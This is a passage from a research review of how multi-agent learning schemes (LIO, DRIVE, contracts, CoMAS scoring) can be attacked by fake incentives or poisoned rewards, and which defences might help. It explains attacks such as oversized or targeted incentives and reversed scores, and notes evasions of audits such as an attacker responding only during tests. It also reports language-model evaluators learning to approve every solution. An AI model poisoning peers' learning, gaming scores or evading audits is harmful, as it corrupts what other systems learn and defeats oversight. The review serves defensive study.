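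This amounts to a fake incentive, which the attacker can send whenever the neighbour does what the attacker wants. Honest requests from other agents can't weaken it, because the formula again uses the most extreme figure. DRIVE doesn't cap rewards or answers, so either kind of lie can be arbitrarily large.

### How many honest neighbours DRIVE needs

According to Altmann and colleagues, punishing defectors in larger groups requires every agent to have at least one neighbour that answers truthfully. They call a set of compliant agents that achieves this a dominating set. If all agents can communicate with each other, any two compliant agents are enough, since each can answer the other and both can answer the rest.

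The paper also turns this into a number of adversaries that the group can tolerate, but position matters more than number. Suppose 11 agents can communicate only with one central agent. If the central agent stops answering, none of the others has a compliant neighbour, even though 11 of the 12 comply. (The paper's count also uses the standard definition of a dominating set, whose members don't need compliant neighbours themselves. In a fully connected group, that would make one honest agent sufficient, which contradicts the paper's own requirement of two.)

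The condition covers only defectors that send requests. Altmann and colleagues concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request, and an attacker would presumably behave this way. The condition also doesn't protect innocent agents, because one honest neighbour ensures that a defector receives a real complaint but can't cancel a false one.

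This analysis is theoretical because every agent in the published DRIVE experiments followed the protocol. Reciprocators retaliate through their ordinary actions, which avoids false reports but leaves them exposed to sabotage.

### Contracts move the trust to an enforcer

Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree on payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract that sets out transfers of reward for particular states and actions. The transfers apply automatically if every agent accepts; otherwise, the agents play the original game. The transfers always add up to zero, so a contract can't create reward.

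They use the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If only one player defects, it gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and the cooperator gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. If both defect, the fines cancel and each gets −2. Cooperating is then better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Both players want to sign because each gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

A contract removes several of LIO's weaknesses. Agents know the terms in advance and can turn them down. Once they have signed, they can't ignore a fine or fail to make a payment. Christoffersen and colleagues write that there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because the contract changes the rewards directly. In a simulation, the environment makes these changes. Outside a simulation, some party has to control every agent's reward, and an attacker that took over that party would control what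 all the agents learned.

The enforcer also needs accurate information about what each agent did, because a contract generally has to refer to every agent's action. Observing the state is enough only if each departure from the agreed behaviour leads to a recognisably different state. If the enforcer relied on agents to report their own actions, an agent could again collect the payment by falsely claiming to have pulled the lever.

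Two problems remain even with a perfect enforcer. First, the proposer can take the entire benefit. Contracts can include a payment for signing, so in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma the proposer could demand 1. The other player would get −1 − 1 = −2, no better than without a contract, and the proposer would get 0, as much as it could get by exploiting a cooperator. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts lead to the best total for the group and acknowledge that this division is unfair. Still, a player that understands the terms never has to accept less than it would get without a contract, whereas a LIO recipient has no such protection.

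The other problem is that a saboteur can veto every proposal and return the group to the original dilemma, losing only its own share of the contract's benefit. In a task with redundancy, such as ER(4,2), the other three agents could manage without the saboteur, but the scheme as defined doesn't let them sign a contract among themselves.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Whose honesty it depends on | Cheapest attack | Evidence |
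|---|---|---|---|
| **LIO** | Every giver | Send payments outside the agreed range, or pay for the wrong action | Experiments with oversized constant payments; calculations for targeted ones |
| **Zero-sum gifting** | The environment that carries out the gifts | Accept the losses and give without limit | Calculated from the rules |
| **Gifting with a fixed budget** | The environment that counts the gifts | Spend the free budget on harmful behaviour | Calculated from the rules |
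| **MATE** | Every neighbour | Reject every token, or send an oversized one | Experiments by Phan and colleagues cover free-riding only; false rejections and oversized tokens are calculations |
| **MEDIATE** | Every agent that contributes to the average | Enter a false token value | Calculated from the rules; experiments show that unequal tokens reduce cooperation |
| **DRIVE** | Every agent that sends requests or answers | To escape punishment, send no requests; to punish an innocent agent, send one very negative answer | Theoretical analysis by Altmann and colleagues; no experiments with dishonest agents |
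| **Contracts** | The enforcer and whoever reports states and actions | Veto every contract | Follows from the rule that all agents must accept |

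## Which checks would protect the agents that receive incentives?

A LIO recipient cannot limit, refuse or question an incentive. In the 2023 PIMbot paper, Nikkhoo and colleagues suggested that agents keep exploring regardless of the incentives they receive, that a central unit manage the exchange of rewards, and that designers make tasks depend on fewer robots. The 2026 PIMbot paper adds limits on incentives, authenticated messages, and logs that auditors can inspect. Neither paper tests these checks, and no later paper appears to have done so. For now, the best evidence comes from calculations based on LIO's published rules and from experiments on reward poisoning with a single learner.

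### Limits per step and per episode

In the simplest check, the recipient's own program clips every incentive to an agreed range before learning from it. With LIO's range for Escape Room, 0 to 2, an incentive of 50 would count as 2 and a negative incentive would count as 0.

A limit per step still lets an attacker keep the group inside. Suppose that in ER(3,1) an honest agent waits at the door and pays the recipient 2 for pulling the lever, while the third agent is the attacker. These are the recipient's returns, calculated with LIO's discount factor of 0.99:

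| Limit on each giver | What the attacker pays | Recipient idles for all five steps | Recipient pulls the lever at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 per step** | 2 at every step | 9.8 | 3 |
| **2 per episode** | 2 at the first step, whatever the recipient does | 2 | 3 |
| **2 per episode** | 0.4 at every step | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| **2 per episode** | 2 at the first idle step | 2 | 1 |
| **2 per episode** | 2 at the fifth idle step | 1.9 | 1 |

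With a limit per episode, the constant attack fails if the attacker spends its whole budget on the first step. Pulling the lever then earns −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, and idling earns only 2. But if the attacker spreads the same budget over five steps, idling again beats pulling at once. (A recipient that could count steps would do better still by waiting and pulling on the fifth, for about 2.9.)

An attacker that gives its incentive of 2 only for idling also wins, by 2 to 1, but it has to time the incentive well. If it gives the incentive at the first idle step, its budget is gone, and the recipient can pull the lever on the second step for a total of about 3. If it waits until the fifth idle step, the recipient can no longer collect the incentive and then pull the lever. Pulling the lever at any step then earns at most 1, while idling throughout earns 1.9.

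A limit per episode becomes much more useful when honest givers outnumber attackers. If a second honest agent also gives 2 for pulling the lever, pulling it immediately earns 3 even if the attacker gives nothing for it. The attacker can't make idling for the whole episode earn more than 2, though it can still cause a short delay. A limit per step gives no such protection, because the attacker could give 2 five times.

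More generally, suppose h honest agents and a attackers can each pay the recipient up to L per episode. Ignoring discounting, pulling at once is better than never pulling if

(h − a) · L > 1

where 1 is the cost of moving to the lever. This assumes that every honest agent offers its full budget for the lever and that an attacker can't pose as several agents, since each false identity would bring another budget.

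### Tight limits weaken honest incentives

By the same formula, honest givers must outnumber attackers by more when the limit is tighter. One more honest giver than attackers is enough if L is 2, but at least three more are needed if L is 0.4. If L is 1 or less, a lone honest giver can't make the lever worth pulling, even in a group with no attacker.

Experiments with fixed tokens suggest that the right token size is hard to guess. For MEDIATE, Altmann and colleagues tried eleven token values from 0 to 8 in versions of the Coin Game with two, four and six agents. Cooperation suffered when tokens were too small or too large, and the range that worked narrowed as the group grew. A token of 1 did well in all of these versions but failed in a two-agent version with scaled-down rewards, so a limit that suits one task could be too strict or too loose for another.

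The right limit can also change while the agents are in use. In their work on DRIVE, Altmann and colleagues mention that rewards might change because of modified specifications, shifts in supply and demand, or faulty sensors. If rewards grew but the limit stayed the same, honest incentives could become almost useless.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives some theoretical support for limits on incentives. It shows that bounding rewards hinders an attacker even when there is only one learner. If rewards are unbounded, an attacker that doesn't know the task can force any target policy on a standard efficient learner, with total manipulation that grows only about as fast as √T over T episodes. If the altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can't always do this by changing rewards alone.

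Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a more exact result for tasks with a finite list of states and actions. An efficient attack is possible only if the attacker can change each reward by more than a threshold, which depends on the task and the target policy. In principle, a designer could calculate this threshold and set the limit below it.

In a social dilemma, however, honest givers also have to change what the recipient learns. A limit low enough to prevent a lone attacker from changing it may also prevent a lone honest giver from doing so. Limits seem worth having because they are easy to apply and stop the crudest attacks, but they require most givers to be honest.

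### Refusing incentives

Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might refuse incentives. Such an agent would need a way to decide which ones to refuse. Refusing payment for any action that lowers its extrinsic reward would not protect it in Escape Room. Pulling the lever lowers that reward by 1 and idling leaves it unchanged, so the recipient would refuse the honest agent's payment for pulling the lever and accept the attacker's payment for idling.

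Refusing all incentives would stop every attack made through them, but it would also turn the recipients into ordinary policy-gradient learners, which never solved the game. A better rule might be to accept incentives only for actions that tend to precede success for the group, such as an escape. To apply this rule, the recipient would need reliable information about the other agents' rewards. In longer tasks, it would also have to work out which of many earlier actions led to the success.

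A right to refuse incentives would also give free-riders an excuse, because other agents couldn't easily tell whether an agent that ignored their incentives was being careful or exploiting them.

### Exploration that ignores incentives

LIO agents already take some actions at random, whatever incentives they get. Nikkhoo and colleagues used LIO's original training settings, so the groups that collapsed under fake incentives presumably had some version of this safeguard.

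Random actions alone rarely produce an escape once the agents have learned to stay at the start. Suppose three honest agents in ER(4,2) each choose a random action 30% of the time, the lowest rate in Yang and colleagues' three-player game, and otherwise stay at the start. Each then goes to the lever 10% of the time and to the door 10% of the time. The chance that two are at the lever and one is at the door at any step is 3 × 0.1³, or 0.3%. Over five steps, they would escape in about 1.5% of episodes, which would look like a success rate near zero.

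Exploration also doesn't correct the rewards. When a recipient tries the lever, it still gains or loses the attacker's incentives, so more exploration can teach it the manipulated rewards more accurately. Exploration probably helps most after an attack ends, because a recipient that still tries the lever can discover that honest agents reward pulling it.

Exploration also benefits honest givers. Yang and colleagues argue that enough of it helps an incentive function keep rewarding the right actions, though it also makes agents stray from cooperation. Nikkhoo and colleagues add that exploration may not help when there is no optimal solution.

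### Authentication proves who paid

The 2026 PIMbot paper recommends authenticating messages between robots, protecting them from alteration, and numbering them so that nobody can resend an old one. These measures would stop an outsider from posing as a member or changing a payment in transit, and would stop one member from sending payments in another's name.

Authentication shows who sent an incentive, but not whether the incentive is fake. All of PIMbot's attackers are real members of the group, so their fake incentives would arrive with valid signatures. Other checks still depend on authentication, because a budget for each giver doesn't limit an attacker who can invent new givers, and an audit can't reliably trace a fake incentive to its sender if messages are easy to forge.

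### What logs and audits would reveal

A log of incentives would expose the crudest attack, since no honest LIO agent can send an incentive of 50. An incentive for the wrong action is harder to judge, because an auditor would need a record of what the recipient did and an idea of what it should have done. Even then, a single bad incentive could be a mistake. An agent that keeps rewarding idling while the group fails would be more suspicious.

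Incentive logs alone can't expose partial communication, but an auditor could reward the suspected agent for a harmless action and see whether it learns to take that action more often. To evade detection, an attacker might respond to incentives only during tests, but it would have to recognise the tests.

The 2026 PIMbot paper also suggests monitoring trends in group reward, variation in incentives and conflicts between gradients, and falling back on safe cooperative behaviour if something looks wrong. Each of these signals has a blind spot:

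- **Group reward** rose faster than usual under partial communication in Escape Room, so a monitor looking for a fall would miss that attack.
- **Variation in incentives** is zero when an attacker sends a constant payment. A monitor would have to treat unusually low variation as a warning too.
- **Conflict between gradients** could mean that incentives pull a recipient away from what its extrinsic reward favours. In a social dilemma, honest incentives are supposed to do this.

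An audit also comes too late to prevent the first harm. By the time anyone notices the attack, the recipient's policy has changed, and blocking further payments won't change it back. Saved copies of earlier policies would help, since the group could return to the last one from before the attack. (The paper also recommends emergency stops and rules that restrict movement near people and obstacles. These could prevent an accident but wouldn't correct what the agents have learned.)

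### A central clearing unit

A central unit could receive every incentive, check it and pass it on. It could enforce budgets that a dishonest giver can't delete, keep the log, and detect patterns that no single recipient sees, such as one agent rewarding several others for idling. But all the agents would depend on it, as they do on the enforcer of a contract.

The unit would still need a way to identify which behaviour should be rewarded. If it checks only amounts, it will accept a reward of 2 that an attacker sends for idling.

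Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that the unit could manage the robots' policies as well as their rewards. That would avoid many attacks, but a unit with so much control could train the group directly to maximise joint reward, and the agents wouldn't need to give each other incentives. Yang and colleagues designed LIO for cases where central training isn't an option because the population is too large or self-interested parties won't accept it. A clearing unit that handles only incentives is therefore the more useful proposal.

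If a task needs fewer robots than the group has, the group can finish it even when one robot idles. This protects the task, but the robots that receive incentives remain just as open to manipulation through those incentives.

### Making givers pay

A clearing unit or the environment could deduct each incentive from the giver's own reward, as in zero-sum gifting. A saboteur would accept the loss. It might not even register the loss, because an attacker controls its own learning program and can leave out deductions, just as partial communication leaves out incentives. A deduction is much harder to ignore if it takes something the attacker needs, such as battery charge or money, and the attacker can't give incentives once that resource runs out.

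One stricter rule would let agents give away only reward they have earned in the current episode, with transfers settled at the end of each step. In the ER(3,1) example, the honest agent at the door earns 10 in the same step that the recipient pulls the lever, so it can cover the incentive of 2. The attacker has earned nothing while everyone is inside, so it can't reward idling. Of the checks considered here, only this one blocks a lone attacker's incentives in that game without also blocking a lone honest giver's.

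The rule would work less well elsewhere. In Cleanup, an attacker could collect apples and use the reward to give harmful incentives, much as it could with Lupu and Precup's replenishable budget. The rule would also prevent an honest agent with no apples yet from rewarding another for starting to clean. No experiment has tested the rule with LIO.

### Combining rules that resist outliers

LIO adds up all the incentives a recipient gets, so one very large incentive can outweigh the rest. DRIVE takes the minimum answer, which one liar can control just as easily. The median, or a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, would limit a single agent's influence. If three givers send 2, 2 and 50, the median is 2.

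These rules work best when honest agents should all report roughly the same thing, which isn't the case in LIO. In a successful escape, often only the agent at the door has a reason to reward pulling the lever. If three givers send 2, 0 and 0, the median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom values, so both rules discard the only useful incentive as an outlier. A two-player game has just one giver, so its incentive can't be compared with any others.

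A median suits MEDIATE better, because its agents are trying to agree on a single token value. A single false entry would barely move the median, however large it was. But MEDIATE's secret sharing reveals only the total, which isn't enough to compute a median. To take a median, the agents would have to give up some privacy or use a more complicated protocol.

### Working backwards from poisoned rewards

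Researchers have tested defences against reward poisoning, though mostly with one learner and no legitimate payments. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker changes rewards as little as possible to make its target policy the best one by some margin. The learner sees only the altered rewards, so it works out which true rewards could have led to them and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those possibilities.

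Suppose action A has a true reward of 0.3 and action B has 0.8. To make A better by a margin of 0.1 with the smallest change in Euclidean distance, the attacker raises A to 0.6 and lowers B to 0.5. A learner given this margin can infer from the gap of exactly 0.1 that the true rewards could be 0.6 − x for A and 0.5 + x for B, for any x of 0 or more. If it chooses each action half the time, it gets 0.55 on average for every x. A learner that maximized the altered rewards would always choose A and get 0.3.

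Banihashem and colleagues tested the method on a chain of four states. The attacker's target policy scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defended learner scored 0.03, and the best possible policy scored 0.34. The defence therefore recovered about 59% of the loss, even though the learner had only an upper limit on the margin, set at twice the true value.

The method relies on the attacker changing rewards as little as possible. If the attacker made A better by 5 instead of 0.1, the gap would no longer match the expected margin, and the learner would have no basis for treating B's reward as suspect. A fake incentive of 50 is far larger than a minimal change. Banihashem and colleagues also note that defences based on removing outliers or robust estimation can reduce some attacks in supervised learning but generally remain vulnerable to poisoning.

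A LIO recipient wouldn't gain much from inferring its true reward, because it already receives the extrinsic part separately from the incentives. Learning only from that part would undo the poisoning, but it would also remove the recipient's reason to cooperate. The recipient needs a way to tell which incentives to trust, which a method that treats every change in reward as an attack can't provide.

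### Guarantees that depend on a small total budget

Some learning algorithms have guarantees against corrupted rewards. Rangi and colleagues cite BARBAR-RL, whose regret grows roughly like √T + C² over T episodes, where C is the total corruption. If C stays well below √T, an attacker can't keep such a learner on a bad policy for most episodes.

That budget is tiny for LIO. Over 20,000 episodes, about as many as honest agents needed in ER(2,1), √T is 141, or 0.007 per episode. An attacker limited to 2 per episode could still give 40,000 in total. To make the guarantee useful, the group would have to limit the total incentives each agent can give over all of training, and honest agents would soon reach that limit too.

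### Training a learner against simulated attackers

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) tests a defence for in-context learners. These agents keep their parameters fixed while in use and adapt by reading a record of their past actions and rewards, so an attacker can mislead them by altering the record.

The defence, AT-DPT, trains the learner and a population of attackers together. The attackers learn to alter rewards to make the learner do badly. Training gives the learner the correct answers so that it learns to find the best action from the altered record.

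In the main test, the learner made 500 choices among five options with unknown average rewards, and the attacker could alter the reward 40% of the time. The table gives regret, so lower is better, and choosing at random would score about 167. A fixed attacker always shifts the reward for a given option by the same amount, while an adaptive one responds to the learner's history. Both attackers trained against AT-DPT.

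| Learner | No attack | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thompson sampling (a standard method)** | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| **The same kind of in-context learner, undefended** | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| **Trimmed mean** | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |
| **AT-DPT, trained against fixed attackers** | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| **AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers** | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

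Training against fixed attackers worked very well against new fixed attackers and hurt performance little when there was no attack. It gave almost no protection against adaptive attackers, although those results varied a lot between runs. Training against adaptive attackers did protect against them, but it raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. The trimmed mean helped only slightly against trained attackers, but it did better than AT-DPT when the changes were random.

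Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested a small grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. When each learner faced an attack aimed at it, AT-DPT averaged a reward of 242 per episode and an undefended learner averaged 144. Without an attack, AT-DPT averaged 267 and the undefended learner 307, so the protection reduced the reward by about 13%.

The general approach could transfer to LIO. Designers could train recipients in simulation alongside honest givers and attackers to learn which patterns of incentives tend to precede failure. The main obstacle is that training requires examples labeled with the best action. AT-DPT's regret against a fixed attacker rose from about 24 to 41 when 30% of those labels gave the second-best action. In a social dilemma, the best action depends on what the other agents are learning, so good labels would be harder to supply.

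The trimmed mean is less promising. It discards extreme rewards from a list of past results for each action, which can work if most of those results are genuine. But an attacker in LIO can reward the recipient every time it idles, so that the list for idling contains no genuine results.

The adaptive results also suggest how to test the checks that the PIMbot papers recommend. Rerunning the constant payment of 50 against a limit of 2 would overstate how well the limit works. A fairer test would train an attacker such as ADMO against each check, and would also run an honest group under the same check to measure how much the check reduces cooperation.

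## How far do the results carry beyond small simulated games?

No published experiment appears to have attacked learned incentives outside a small simulation. PIMbot tested groups of two to four agents, each with two or three options.

The simulated TurtleBot3 robots make these games look more realistic than they are. For its Gazebo case study, the 2026 PIMbot paper varied the room layout and the robots' starting positions and added a little noise to their sensors and movements, but each robot was still learning which of three places to go to. The paper also concludes from Stag Hunt that PIMbot scales to "highly complex, trust-dependent continuous domains", although the paper defines the game as a single choice between hunting a stag and a hare.

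### The Jetson test measured what the attack costs to run

The 2026 PIMbot paper also reports a test of ADMO, its combined attack on payments and actions, on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that robots can carry. The board ran the networks that choose actions and payments, while the game ran on another machine. Each action lasted two steps to hide the delay between the machines.

The test compared runs with and without ADMO in Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma, using both LIO agents and Reciprocators. The paper describes how decision time and power were measured but gives no figures for either. Its plots show CPU load, GPU load and temperature. The chip stayed below about 54°C throughout, and the paper concludes that the attack adds a modest load, mostly on the CPU.

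That conclusion is plausible, because the networks are small (about 33,000 weights connect their two hidden layers) and balancing the two losses requires solving only three equations per update. The plots are weaker evidence for it. In Escape Room with LIO agents, processor load peaked at about 275% without the attack and about 220% with it, where 100% is one fully busy core. With Reciprocators, the chip got hotter under attack, but the plotted Escape Room run also lasted about 3,000 seconds, compared with 400 without the attack.

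The paper gives no success rates for the Jetson runs. They show that a robot's computer could run the attack, which says little about whether the attack would work on physical robots. Those robots would have to recognise each other's actions through real sensors and exchange payments over a network that sometimes loses messages. (The ethics statement mentions a fenced laboratory with small robots, but the paper contains no results from one.)

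Training time is another obstacle. Honest LIO agents needed about 20,000 episodes in ER(2,1). If each move took a physical robot ten seconds, that many episodes at five moves each would take up to 11.6 days without a break. The 1,800 episodes before the fake-incentive collapse would take up to 25 hours. A designer would probably train the robots in simulation instead, where an attacker may have no access to them.

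### Two conditions for an attack through incentives

An attack through incentives needs a recipient that is still learning when the attacker can reach it, and the incentive must enter the reward that the recipient learns from. A robot that trains in simulation and then keeps a fixed policy fails the first condition, so an incentive payment would not change its behaviour. A partner that idles or misleads the robot could still reduce its performance.

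Most language-model agents don't meet the first condition either, because their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while they work. A payment can change such an agent's next decision but not its weights.

A delay between the payment and the learning wouldn't prevent an attack. Suppose a company retrains its purchasing agent every month on the agent's own transactions, with the money made or saved as the reward. A supplier that gave small rebates for one kind of order could teach the next version of the agent to prefer that order. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* raises a similar concern about language models that continue to learn from interactions with other agents.

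### Language models that learn from each other's scores

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reviewed methods that let agents reward each other or shape each other's learning. They found that these methods were all limited to relatively simple reinforcement-learning agents and environments, with no real transfer to language-model agents or to real-world domains with the infrastructure to monitor other agents and give them incentives. They also doubted that a remedy would help if it required every agent to use the same learning algorithm, because competing companies develop their agents independently. LIO has this problem, since its givers need to know how recipients learn.

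Part of that assessment is now out of date. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, one language model steered another's weight updates through its moves alone. The shaping agent exploited its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma and averaged 0.99 per round in matching pennies, where two ordinary learners roughly broke even. In Stag Hunt, it helped both players, raising their average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. The experiments used one small model, Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single word or letter. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy in social dilemmas. A method that takes the other player's learning into account trained them to cooperate and to punish greedy players. Neither study gave the agents a way to pay each other.

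The closest equivalent to LIO's channel is a score. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained language models that discuss questions in mathematics, coding and science. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for flaws in it, and a third gives a score from 1 to 3. The program picks an agent at random for each job. The score then sets two rewards:

solver's reward = (score − 1)/2

evaluator's reward = (3 − score)/2

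A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the evaluator 0, and a score of 1 reverses these rewards. The scorer gets 0 for a valid score and −1 for an unreadable one. Reinforcement learning then updates each agent's weights using that agent's own rewards.

Training four agents, each a copy of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, on 2,000 questions improved results on all seven benchmarks. A trained agent answering alone gained at most 2.2 percentage points, but in one multi-agent set-up, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 52.6% to 72.4%.

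Xue and colleagues didn't include a dishonest scorer, but we can estimate from their rules what one could do. Giving the other agents inflated rewards wouldn't work, because the largest reward is 1 and the algorithm subtracts the average reward before each update. Reversing the scores could do more damage. For example, one of the four agents, which does a quarter of the scoring, could always give correct solutions a score of 1 and wrong ones a score of 3.

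| Accuracy of the three honest scorers | Average reward for a correct solution | Average reward for a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **80%** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **60%** | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The attacker reverses the lesson once the honest scorers' accuracy falls below two-thirds. To do this, the attacker would have to recognise correct solutions better than the honest scorers do, which is most realistic when the questions are hard or the attacker planted the error itself.

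Scores can also mislead agents when none of them is dishonest. In a version with two agents, Xue and colleagues removed the separate scoring step and rewarded evaluators for agreeing with each other. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards its maximum of 1 as the agents learned to approve every solution, but the agents ended up performing worse than the untrained model.

Other training methods have similar channels. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), a Solver agent gets most of its reward from a Judge agent's score, so that it can train on questions without known answers. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) lets different models use each other's attempts at a task, and the rewards those attempts earned, in their own training. A model that shared false rewards could presumably mislead the rest.

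*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tackles dishonesty by evaluating and training language models with peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other participants' answers. The paper proves that a participant is worse off if it alone deceives. The proofs don't cover participants that deceive together, although an appendix gives some first results on collusion.

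None of these studies shows one language model paying another to change what it learns, and none tests an attacker that abuses such payments. The scorer in CoMAS has no stake in the score, whereas a LIO giver pays because the change in the recipient benefits the giver. Payments that enter learning directly still appear mainly in tiny games. In *History Matters* (2026), for example, two agents using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, take turns in a game with two alternating phases. They reached full cooperation when one could pay the other for help under a contract that made the paid agent comply. These payments are real transfers, unlike those in LIO.

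### Payments that only change a decision

Language models can respond sharply to incentives without any learning. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models a choice between earning a reward for themselves and paying to discover a hidden danger that threatened another agent. The prompt stated the payoffs. In the most controlled version, helping the other agent changed the model's own payoff by

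α − 0.35 − k

where α is the model's share of the team's reward, 0.35 is the personal reward it gives up, and k is the cost of looking. A purely self-interested model should start helping when α exceeds 0.35 + k. Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions per model and compared this threshold with the point at which each model began to help more than half the time. The average error was 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8.

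| Model | Helps when it loses 0.05 by helping | Helps when it breaks even | Helps when it gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| **Nemotron-3 Ultra** | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Sol's choice therefore reversed when its payoff changed by 0.1. A LIO recipient would need many episodes to change that much. Other models were harder to influence. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping reduced its reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it put the other agent's safety ahead of its own loss.

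The incentives in this experiment came from the rules of the game. The result suggests that a small bribe could change what some models do, but the offer would also have to be credible. In the contract experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the models could rely on the promised payments, but an attacker's partners couldn't rely on the attacker to pay.

Researchers are also building larger markets to study manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates trade between language-model agents for customers and restaurants, and tests persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads). *BazaarBench* (2026) runs a second-hand market with 100 agents for 30 simulated days. It tests a new model by using it for 20 of the agents, leaving the other 80 unchanged, and checking message and transaction records for six types of safety failure. These attacks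 and failures concern decisions made during a trade, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on learning.

### Payments that alter memory or survival

Some markets fall between these two cases because payments have lasting effects without changing the models' weights. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents built on five language models hired each other for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The hiring agent had to pay at least half of the agreed price and decided how much of the rest to pay after inspecting the work. Agents kept notes on past trades and revised their written beliefs after each round. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

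A dishonest customer in this market could push a competent agent towards removal by underpaying it. An agent that bids 10 for a job that costs it 6, but receives only 5, loses 1 instead of earning 4. It might also write down a false lesson about which jobs are worth taking. Deliberate underpayment would be hard to distinguish from honest error. In the experiment, 14% of adequate work earned less than 95% of the agreed price, partly because customers were bad at judging work of middling quality.

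Liu and colleagues argue that reputation helps, since agents with a better record of paying tended to finish richer. The correlation was 0.44, but it doesn't show that paying fairly made agents richer, because a more capable model might both judge work better and earn more. When agents were instructed to behave adversarially, trade between different model families fell, but the researchers didn't identify a general effect on the value the market produced.

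In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. These payments signal which earlier steps were useful and help determine which agents survive. An attacker could therefore overbid to keep a harmful predecessor in the system, at least until the attacker ran out of money.

Rewards can also change an agent's standing instructions. Malenfant used a program that rewrote a model's prompt to raise the team's score. For one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid to look for the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt relied on a pattern that usually predicted which option was dangerous. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one test and zero in another. An attacker who could influence the team's scores could presumably influence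 the prompt, so a model with fixed weights isn't necessarily safe from poisoned rewards.

### Making honesty worthwhile instead of assuming it

LIO assumes that participants are honest, while mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants, assumes they may not be. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models AI agents that may hide their objectives, abilities and beliefs, and may take actions nobody observes. It extends a one-period model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris to relationships that continue over time.

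Tian proves a version of the revelation principle. If a designer can achieve an outcome with some set of rules, it can also achieve that outcome with rules under which each agent does best by reporting truthfully and then following the recommended action. The rules have to deter lying and ignoring the recommendation together, because an agent can lie and then choose whatever action makes the lie most profitable.

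In Escape Room, for example, a robot that gets a reward of 2 just for announcing that it will pull the lever does better by lying. If the reward comes only after someone confirms that the robot is at the lever, pulling the lever earns 1 and lying earns 0.

The theory relies on trust in a designer instead of trust in the agents. Tian assumes that the designer commits to the rules in advance and controls rewards, future opportunities and access to tools. LIO has no such designer. Tian's theory also requires that some claims can be checked. For example, an agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, but it can't always demonstrate an ability it lacks.

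Hammond and colleagues recommend extending peer incentives to the most advanced models. If developers do this by copying LIO's channel, they will also create the conditions that PIMbot's attacks require.
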